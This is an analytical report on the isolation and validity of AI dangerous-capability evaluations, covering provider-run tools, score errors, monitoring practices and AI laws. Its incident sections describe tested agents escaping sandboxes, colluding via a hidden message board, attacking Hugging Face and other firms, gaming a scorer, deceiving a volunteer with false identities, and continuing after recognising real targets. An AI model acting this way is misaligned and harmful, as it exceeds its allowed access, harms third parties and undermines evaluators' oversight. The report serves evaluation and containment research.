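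An evaluator who has the model's weights can remove the provider from the test. They can check the files' hashes, load the model, disconnect the machine from the internet and control every tool. METR's software has a "self-hosted" label for models that run on the evaluator's own infrastructure, where no third party receives the data. An evaluator could run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b this way. If they used the same model through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's servers would be part of the test.

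An evaluator who has the weights can get strong evidence about the model, but less about the product customers use, because the provider may add instructions, safety classifiers or search, or serve a later version. The evaluator also has to pay for suitable hardware and configure the serving software correctly, since a poor configuration can lower the model's score.

For closed models, this kind of access conflicts with developers' efforts to protect the weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company tightened control of its weights after the July attack and quarantined those of the main model involved.

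### Why providers limit access

Providers have good security reasons to limit access. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards, and an internal model may be dangerous to run at all. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face incident and restricted research access to it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either, which makes it less likely that the restriction was meant only to keep outsiders out.

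METR nevertheless wants more access in future investigations, with outside experts able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases of agents from large AI companies defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results. Running a model on the provider's premises would answer the concern about stolen weights, because the weights would not have to leave. Running a model that had recently broken out of a sandbox would still be risky, so the provider would first need a more secure environment.

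OpenAI gave trade secrets as the reason for many of its redactions, including those covering how it had trained and used the internal model. METR's paraphrases and redaction notes are a reasonable answer when the secret detail has little effect on the conclusion. They work less well for a claim about isolation, which may depend on the network design that the provider wants to keep private. An evaluator could inspect that design confidentially and publish only a conclusion, but readers would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the provider.

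Giving an evaluator access also takes staff time and computing power. On 3 August, METR asked OpenAI for a broader collection of data, but offered to continue with what it had if it could state the limitations clearly. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying that assembling everything METR had requested would take substantial extra time. By 15 August, OpenAI had nevertheless supplied a larger set of transcripts, which was narrower than METR's original request but contained nearly all the relevant activity. A more limited request therefore met most of METR's need with work that OpenAI was willing to do.

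## What leaks and hidden limits do to dangerous-capability tests

A developer may use a dangerous-capability test to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Unnoticed web access can raise the model's score, which may lead the developer to delay or restrict the model unnecessarily. The more dangerous error is a score that is too low, because the developer may then release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. This can happen when nobody notices that a provider restricted the model or switched to a weaker fallback during the test.

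### How far the score can move

Suppose that something on the provider's side changes the conditions in some runs of a test. Let p be the success rate under the intended conditions, s the share of runs affected, and q the success rate in those runs. The evaluator then sees

observed rate = (1 − s)p + sq

The table works through two invented examples. In both, the developer has to add safeguards if the model's success rate is 25% or more.

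| | Unnoticed search | Unnoticed blocking |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, p | 20% | 40% |
| Share of runs affected, s | 15% | 60% |
| Success rate in those runs, q | 90% | 10% |
| Calculation | 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 90% | 0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 10% |
| Observed rate | 30.5% | 22% |
| True position | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
| Reported position | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |

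The error is the observed rate minus p, which equals s(q − p). It therefore depends on the share of runs affected and on how much the change alters the success rate in those runs. In the search example, 7.1% of runs would be enough to push the score over the threshold, because search adds 70 percentage points to the success rate in affected runs. In the blocking example, half the runs would have to be affected, because blocking subtracts only 30 points.

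Repeating the test narrows the confidence interval, which makes the score look more certain, but it doesn't remove the error caused by the leak. With 1,000 independent runs, the standard error of the 30.5% score is about 1.5 points, but the leak still adds 10.5 points.

The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the true success rate is 30%, a tenth of the runs have search and succeed 90% of the time, and three-tenths are blocked and succeed 10% of the time. The observed rate is also 30%, even though 40% of the runs did not take place under the intended conditions. If the evaluator then fixes the leak but not the blocking, the score becomes less accurate.

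#### What is known about the size of the errors

For search, Han and colleagues' figure of about 3% of questions on one public benchmark gives a rough idea of s, though it comes from older search tools. For fallbacks, s can be much larger. Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The effect on the score depends on the fallback model. If Fable 5 would have succeeded 40% of the time and its replacement 30%, the observed rate would be 36.5%, a fairly small error. If the API had refused without a fallback and the harness had scored each refusal as zero, the rate would be 26%.

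The evidence for the downward error is weaker, because a count of refusals doesn't show how the model would have scored without them. Published reports often leave out other limits too. Only 13% of the documents Angulo and colleagues audited included the elicitation budget, which is how much effort the evaluator put into getting the model's best performance.

#### Why dropping the affected runs may not fix the score

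An evaluator who can identify the affected runs might drop them. This recovers p only if those runs were typical, but a model may be most likely to look for outside help when it is stuck. In the search example, suppose the model would have failed every affected task without search. The true rate over all tasks is still 20%, but the remaining 85% of runs have a success rate of 23.5%, because the hardest tasks were dropped.

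The cybersecurity test that led to the attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence of this pattern. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Rerunning the affected tasks under the intended conditions is better than leaving them out. Blocking raises the same problem, since safety classifiers are likely to stop the most dangerous requests, which may be unusually hard or easy for the model.

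### Whether a test should allow search

Search is a source of error only if the test is meant to exclude it, and evaluators have disagreed about whether tests should exclude it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the case for allowing internet access. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. It allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it too, and it describes such choices as common practice.

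The same argument applies to biology. Someone trying to make a pathogen can search the scientific literature, so a test without search may understate what that person could do with the model's help. Omitting search would be a serious flaw in a test used to decide whether to release a product that includes it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) takes the opposite default, asking outside evaluators to run all cyber evaluations without internet access. Exceptions for pre-release models depend on whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. Anthropic's reason is containment, but there is also a measurement argument for testing without search. Such a test isolates what the model itself contributes, and its conditions don't change whenever a website does.

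Another objection to search is that a model can find a published solution to the exercise. Real targets don't come with one, so success of this kind is weak evidence that the model could carry out a real attack. This objection applies only to published solutions. Real attackers also read documentation and look up known vulnerabilities, so a test that excludes these leaves out part of the job. Private tasks would meet much of the objection, although a model might reveal them in its search queries.

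#### What AISI's test cost

In ten of AISI's 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

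These shares aren't reliable estimates of the models' general rates of misbehaviour, because AISI had disabled the providers' cyber classifiers and some task prompts were faulty. The runs were also not independent, because open internet access let one agent leave public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This is a problem for the score as well as for safety.

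AISI now treats internet access as something an evaluator has to justify, and is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges. It already used such controls in its other evaluations. In practice this is close to Anthropic's position, so the two still disagree mostly about how often an exception is worthwhile.

#### Reporting both conditions

An evaluator can run the test with and without search and publish both scores, because they answer different questions.

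| Condition | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model without search | What can the model do with its training and the tools in the sandbox? | OpenAI's and Anthropic's offline cyber tests in 2026, as the companies intended them |
| The model with search | What can the model do when it can also use the web? | AISI's cyber ranges in July 2026 |
| People with the web, with and without the model | How much does the model add to what people can already find? | The invented biology test below |

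Suppose novices have to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. Of those with only web access, 30% produce a workable plan, compared with 45% of those who also have a model that cannot search and 50% of those who also have a model that can. The model adds 15 points, and its search tool adds only five more, since the novices could already look things up. An evaluator who tested the model without the novices might find a much larger effect of search, but that result would be a weaker measure of the help a person would get.

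A leak in the offline condition makes search look less important than it is. Suppose the true success rates are 20% without search and 60% with it, a difference of 40 percentage points. If 15% of the supposedly offline runs have the same search access, the measured offline rate rises to 26% and the difference shrinks to 34 points. The measured difference is (1 − s) times the true one, where s is the share of offline runs with search access. If the leak is large enough, a reader could conclude that the model barely needs the web, even though it used the web in some of the offline runs.

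An evaluator may also be able to give a model information without letting its commands reach real systems. For example, the evaluator could keep the sandbox offline, install the necessary tools beforehand, and allow a provider-run search that uses only stored pages. The model could read about known vulnerabilities but could not attack a website from the sandbox. This setup wouldn't protect private test questions, and the evaluator would have to trust the provider to use only stored pages.

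### The July 2026 incidents

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April. The table uses OpenAI's first account (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and Meta's statement as reported in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

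| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | To measure how well models exploit software flaws | To measure how well models break into a fictional network and find a hidden flag | To measure a model's cybersecurity skills |
| Who ran the environment | OpenAI | Irregular, an outside evaluator | Irregular |
| Intended internet access | Only the installation of software packages, through an internal service | None | None |
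| Why the models could get online | They broke through the restrictions | A configuration error left a connection open | A configuration error left a connection open |
| Outside organisations affected | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Three organisations | One company |

In every case, the models got out through the test environment's own network. None of the companies attributes the access to a provider-run tool, so a model proxy that refused web search and content references would not have prevented these incidents. But the incidents show what a capable model may do once it has outside access, especially when the usual safeguards are off.

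#### OpenAI

OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal one, on the ExploitGym benchmark. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

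Hugging Face detected the activity on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July the company linked the attack to its own agents. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent use a message board and gain internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, but the people who led the security response in early July did not understand the significance of those observations.

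OpenAI's first statement describes the agents as taking test solutions from Hugging Face's database, but METR's later investigation found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most agents had already derived the answer to their task without solving it as intended, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check their method. OpenAI concluded that the attack did not improve the score. In this test, the shortcut that came before the attack was a bigger threat to the score than the attack itself, so the size of a security incident is a poor guide to the size of the measurement error.

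#### Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In the most serious, Claude obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

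Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even if all six had counted as successes, they would hardly have changed an overall score, yet in those runs Claude gained access to the systems of three organisations. An evaluator who looked only for an effect on the score could easily have dismissed the leak. Anthropic counted only cases of unauthorised access to real systems, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude went online.

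The evaluation prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that everything was simulated. The internal model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees some reason for optimism in the newest model's behaviour, but three incidents in different exercises can't establish a trend.

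In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to a failure of the harness and operations than to a failure of alignment (the model's own aims and conduct). By 31 August, it was describing them as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The later description fits the Opus 4.7 runs better, because a false prompt cannot fully explain why a model continues after recognising that its target is real.

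#### Meta

Meta has disclosed much less. Its statement of 5 August says an error by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and CTV News quotes Meta as saying the model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the company's internal systems.

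Meta (2026) had released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July after rating its remaining risk as "moderate or lower" in every area it assessed. The incident is weak evidence against that rating because, according to the US broadcaster KEYT, Irregular told reporters that it involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated cyber action.

Irregular also said it was the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI's separate incident at Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website, came from that environment too. There were therefore fewer independent failures than companies involved. One evaluator's configuration error affected three developers, and the attack on Hugging Face had a different cause.

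#### Why the models had fewer safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because refusals would have hidden some of what the models could do. Switching them off also removes a protection if a model gets out of the test environment. OpenAI had also reduced its models' refusals of cyber requests. Anthropic's models kept their ordinary safety training, and Anthropic believes its production safeguards would have blocked what the models did.

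After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This rate reflects the model's inclination to attack, not its skill, so the same prompt might not lower a capability score by as much. But the result suggests that evaluators should be cautious about comparing two tests if the provider may have added different instructions to them.

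### How a blocked task can lead to a leak

In the formula, leaks and hidden limits are separate problems, but a hidden limit can cause a leak. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional target before it turned to real ones. Many of the OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that could not be solved as specified. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the permitted scope.

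Impossible tasks don't fully explain this behaviour. AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, and the internal model in Anthropic's third incident eventually stopped without finding the flag. But the two occur together often enough that evaluators should treat unexplained failures as a possible safety problem, not only as lost points. If a proxy silently removes a tool or file that the task depends on, the model may look for another way to get it.

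A false statement in the prompt can make this worse. If the provider's search tool is still active, a prompt that describes the test as offline is false. Anthropic's prompt made the same kind of false statement, and the company now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. That instruction applies whatever the configuration, and it gives the model less reason to assume that a real website is part of the exercise.

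Such an instruction is a useful precaution, but it does not show that the test is isolated. Angulo and colleagues exclude it from their list of controls because a test's validity should not depend on whether the tested model obeys.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. By the end of August it had resumed them with a classifier that watches for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. Outside evaluators who test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

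- Before testing, the evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The evaluator checks that each task can be solved.
- The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and ends the run if the model leaves its scope.

The last practice also requires the provider to return the model's reasoning in full, because an outside evaluator cannot fully monitor it otherwise.

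OpenAI added network controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from giving a model internet access. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training runs and evaluations that use tools with a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic for a new kind of attack, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

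OpenAI promised in early August to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests with evaluators and how it assesses requests for internet access or lower safeguards in those tests. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards to its environment and began writing a white paper on containment.

Meta said it was investigating and promised a full retrospective, according to Gizmodo. Also in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta how Irregular's sandbox was supposed to work, which standards applied to it, and when Meta first detected the activity. Without such details, outsiders can't judge whether Meta's own controls failed or it relied entirely on Irregular's.

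Most of these changes concern the sandbox and the monitoring of the run. Anthropic's practices allow the test environment one outside connection, to the model's own API, and require the evaluator to keep the API keys outside the environment. These rules would have closed the route in the Irregular incidents. They leave open the route through the provider's servers, and the published practices do not mention provider-run tools. An evaluator who follows them still has to block those tools separately, for example with a model proxy.

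## What laws and audit standards require

A developer can comply with California's and New York's AI safety laws even if nobody has checked whether an outside test was offline. The EU's Code of Practice sets much stricter conditions for tests, but it has no specific rule on tools that run on the provider's servers. The US federal government has a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The table compares the four regimes as of December 2026.

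| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Does it require outside testing? | Yes, with two exceptions | No, only disclosure of how far outsiders were involved | No, only the same disclosure | No, developers may offer the government access |
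| Must the tested model match the deployed one? | The test must match the expected use, including tools | No rule | No rule | Not public |
| Must anyone disclose or disable provider-run features? | Not by name, but general duties to describe the test apply | No rule | No rule, but the regulator may add reporting duties | Not public |
| Who can check? | The EU's AI Office | The state Attorney General | The Attorney General and a new state office | Federal agencies, including the NSA |

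### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, get access to models or order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

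Developers that sign must have independent outside evaluators, as well as their own teams, test their models for serious risks. They can go without outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

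The Code also states that evaluators should get adequate time, computing power and information, including the system prompt. Where appropriate, they should get the model's raw reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

Under the Code, tests should match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent tools, but evaluators don't have to test the exact product that customers use. If a developer plans to sell a model with web search, an offline test alone would probably not be enough. The Code also lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update the developer's report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. A developer that adds search after the outside test may therefore have to reassess the model before releasing the change.

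#### Better protection against low scores than against leaks

The Code deals with hidden limits more thoroughly than with leaks. Developers must give evaluators a version of the model with fewer safeguards and provide enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower a score. They must also describe all their safety mitigations to the AI Office. This should cover most fallback models, although the Code does not mention them.

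The Code covers leaks only through a general requirement that results be free of methodological flaws. Its examples include keeping test questions out of the training data and disclosing "environmental parameters", but not preventing the model from looking up answers during the test. It also does not mention content references or saved conversations. An evaluator could reasonably argue that unnoticed search violates the general requirement, but the Code contains no specific instruction to check for it.

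The AI Office could discover some leaks from transcripts, because developers must give it at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If search was active in 15% of the runs, five samples have a 56% chance of including an affected run. If it was active in 1%, the chance is about 5%, and the AI Office would need 299 samples to raise it to 95%. It can ask for more samples, but would need a reason to suspect a problem. Even an affected sample may look normal if the provider's search results are encrypted.

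Developers may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. A developer that keeps prompts for 30 days, as Anthropic does by default for Claude Fable 5.2, therefore seems to need that permission. Evaluators have a reason to grant it, at least for records of tool use, if they want the developer's logs as evidence of isolation.

The Code also mentions sandboxes and attested hardware, but as ways to stop a model from copying its own weights or an intruder from stealing them. It does not require developers to give evaluators the attestation reports. If it were extended to require this, developers that already use such hardware would have less work to do than if they had to build a new system for evaluators.

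Readers outside the AI Office may see very little of this information. The AI Office gets the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Developers have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", a requirement they could meet by stating that none were.

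SB 53 has no rules on evaluators' access, the test environment or the configuration of the tested model. Giving a model to an evaluator does not count as deployment, so a private test before release doesn't trigger the duty to publish. Developers have to report again when they release a substantially modified version, but each developer defines "substantial" in its own framework, so adding web search might not require a new report.

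The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments to an earlier version of the bill that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

#### When a leak could break the law

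A voluntary promise about isolation can become enforceable in California, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that commits in its framework to running certain tests without internet access could be in breach if it leaves search on. The risk of a penalty also gives cautious developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

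The law bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that reported a test as offline without knowing about a leak might therefore be protected. Whether its statement was reasonable could depend on what checks it had run, especially now that Prime Intellect has publicised the route through the inference API.

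SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. A test in which the model retrieves such information from a web page is therefore weak evidence of catastrophic risk under this definition. An evaluator who does not know that search was on may mistake the retrieval for dangerous knowledge in the model.

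Few leaks would have to be reported as incidents. SB 53 limits reportable incidents to those involving death or injury, catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. A case in which a model only reads a benchmark's answers would not qualify. The EU Code has a broader category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days. An attack on an outside company during a test might qualify under it.

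Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a serious problem for isolation, because the evidence of whether an evaluation was isolated is in logs that outsiders rarely see. SB 53 protects employees who assess the relevant risks and report dangers, but it is unclear whether this protection covers an outside evaluator's staff.

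#### New York's power to add rules

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped third-party audits, as California's law did.

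New York and California have very similar requirements for developers' frameworks and transparency reports, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. New York also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

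A more important difference for evaluators is that a new office in New York's financial regulator can add reporting and publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. The office could require developers to disclose how a tested model was configured, which neither state's law currently requires.

### The US framework for testing before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Under the order, the National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks, and its director decides which models the order's framework covers. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) also names the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA among the bodies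 that develop the benchmarks.

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this period comes before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The order asks for government testing, so it does not entitle independent evaluators such as METR to access. The government already had some experience of such tests through CAISI, a centre at NIST, which has voluntary agreements with major developers to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

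The order rules out a licensing requirement, but an analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation may become nearly mandatory, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Events later that month support this view. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

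Outsiders can't tell how the government handles provider-run tools. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Answers to classified questions are less likely to be on the web, so search poses less risk. But every question sent over an ordinary inference API reaches the provider's servers, so the agencies presumably need a more protected route than most evaluators use.

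### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It released the standard at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. AEF-1 is a private standard, so it cannot oblige a developer to accept outside testing.

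Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. For example, its employment check misses past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly ban control by one. Bak-Coleman doubts that any such rules can remove the pressure on an evaluator who fears losing access after an unfavourable report.

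The last point is plausible because METR has acknowledged that its wish for future invitations affected how it drafted a report. That pressure matters for isolation because an evaluator often needs the provider's help to investigate a leak and may hesitate to publish an awkward gap in the evidence. These criticisms concern who does the evaluating and do not settle whether AEF-1 covers provider-run features.

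In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. They should also disclose their methods, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the evaluation. A full description of access would probably have to mention the provider's tools, but the wording would let an evaluator write only that they "had API access".

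### Whether API access is enough for an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so good results on a sample may not carry over to others. With only that access, they also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so if a request fails, they may not know whether the model lacked the ability or a filter blocked the answer.

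The paper recommends two further kinds of access. With white-box access, auditors can examine a model's weights and internal activity, search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and fine-tune the model to reveal hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information such as the training data, the code, the developer's own test results and details of deployment. The paper suggests protecting the developer through secure rooms on the developer's premises, interfaces that don't reveal the weights, and legal agreements.

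The case for white-box access is persuasive for a broad safety audit, but such access does not solve the isolation problem. An evaluator could inspect every weight and still not know whether the provider's servers ran a web search. Information about the deployment, such as the server's network settings and a log of its outside connections, is more useful for that. API access may be enough for a narrower claim, such as how well a publicly available service performs, as long as the evaluator can establish which features were on.

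#### Graded access and assurance

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that independent auditors typically have access only to public APIs. It describes a proposal by Brundage and colleagues from 28 institutions that sets out eight principles of AI auditing, including independence, access to information and continuous monitoring, and four assurance levels. The levels range from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

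Such levels could make claims about isolation easier to compare. A test of a public API with a restrictive proxy might support a claim about what the evaluator requested, but a claim about what the servers did would need a higher level, with access to the provider's records. Other researchers have proposed access levels that correspond to the EU Code's standards for "appropriate" access, which would make the Code's general wording easier to apply.

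More access does not guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that major companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. For checking isolation, six days in a company's offices could be less useful than a complete log of one test if the evaluators never see the relevant servers' records.

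#### Developers' objections

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. But it presents them as a complement to internal assessment, to be used "where appropriate". This would leave developers much discretion over when outsiders test their models and what the testers can see.

Security is the best reason for that discretion. The theft of METR's API key and the configuration error at Irregular show that an evaluator's security can fail, and a failure would do more harm if the evaluator held a closed model's weights. To address this risk, the EU Code requires evaluators to have appropriate security and allows developers to protect their models when they grant deeper access.

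Security is a weak reason to withhold basic facts about a test, because disclosing that search was off, or that a fallback model answered 12 requests, would not help anyone steal a model. If the developer alone decides what is appropriate, it can also avoid the tests most likely to embarrass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose. This is overstated, since government institutes also run tests, but those institutes depend largely on developers' cooperation too.

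### What an evaluation report should state

Readers need to know a test's conditions to judge its result. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose enough information for others to assess an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it. The following items would apply this principle to isolation.

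| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The name requested, the name in the responses, and known differences from the deployed model |
| Route | The company whose servers answered, any gateway, and special account features |
| Tools | Every tool available to the model, where it ran, and whether search used live or stored pages |
| Content references | Whether requests could contain web addresses or file IDs, and which ones the provider loaded |
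| Stored state | Whether conversations, files, containers or saved answers could carry over between runs |
| Fallbacks | How many requests a classifier refused or another model answered, and how the evaluator scored them |
| Proxy policy | What the proxy refused or changed, and whether a run could bypass it |
| Checks made | Control tasks, log comparisons and transcript reviews, with their results and who carried them out |

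An evaluator should be able to enter "unknown" for any item. For example, they may know which model they requested but have no evidence of its numerical precision. Naming a specific gap is more informative than saying generally that the test was "isolated".

A useful entry under checks might report that all 60 control tasks failed, that every request ID in the transcript matched the provider's records, and that nobody could inspect the provider's network. A reader can then calculate an upper bound on the control tasks' success rate and see what has not been verified.

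AISI notes a tension between openness about methods and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also doesn't settle how flexible a report template should be, given how much evaluations vary. Publishing most of the items here poses little danger because they describe the setup, not the tasks. The exact proxy rules are an exception, since a future model might learn from them how to avoid a control. An evaluator could publish the categories of request that the proxy refused and give the full rules to a regulator.

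#### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The access details in METR's 2026 account of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation are mostly the model version and the access route. METR also discloses the terms of its agreement with OpenAI, which helps readers judge the report's independence.

The access details are not enough to tell whether the test was isolated. A reader would also need to know whether METR left Codex's web search on and whether METR set its proxy to refuse provider-run tools. The "railfree" version OpenAI supplied probably refused fewer requests, but only a count would show how many refusals remained.

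METR could supply most of the missing items from its own records, including the tools it offered, the proxy's settings and the results of any control tasks. It would need OpenAI's help to confirm that the servers made no other connections, added no instructions and used no unreported fallback.
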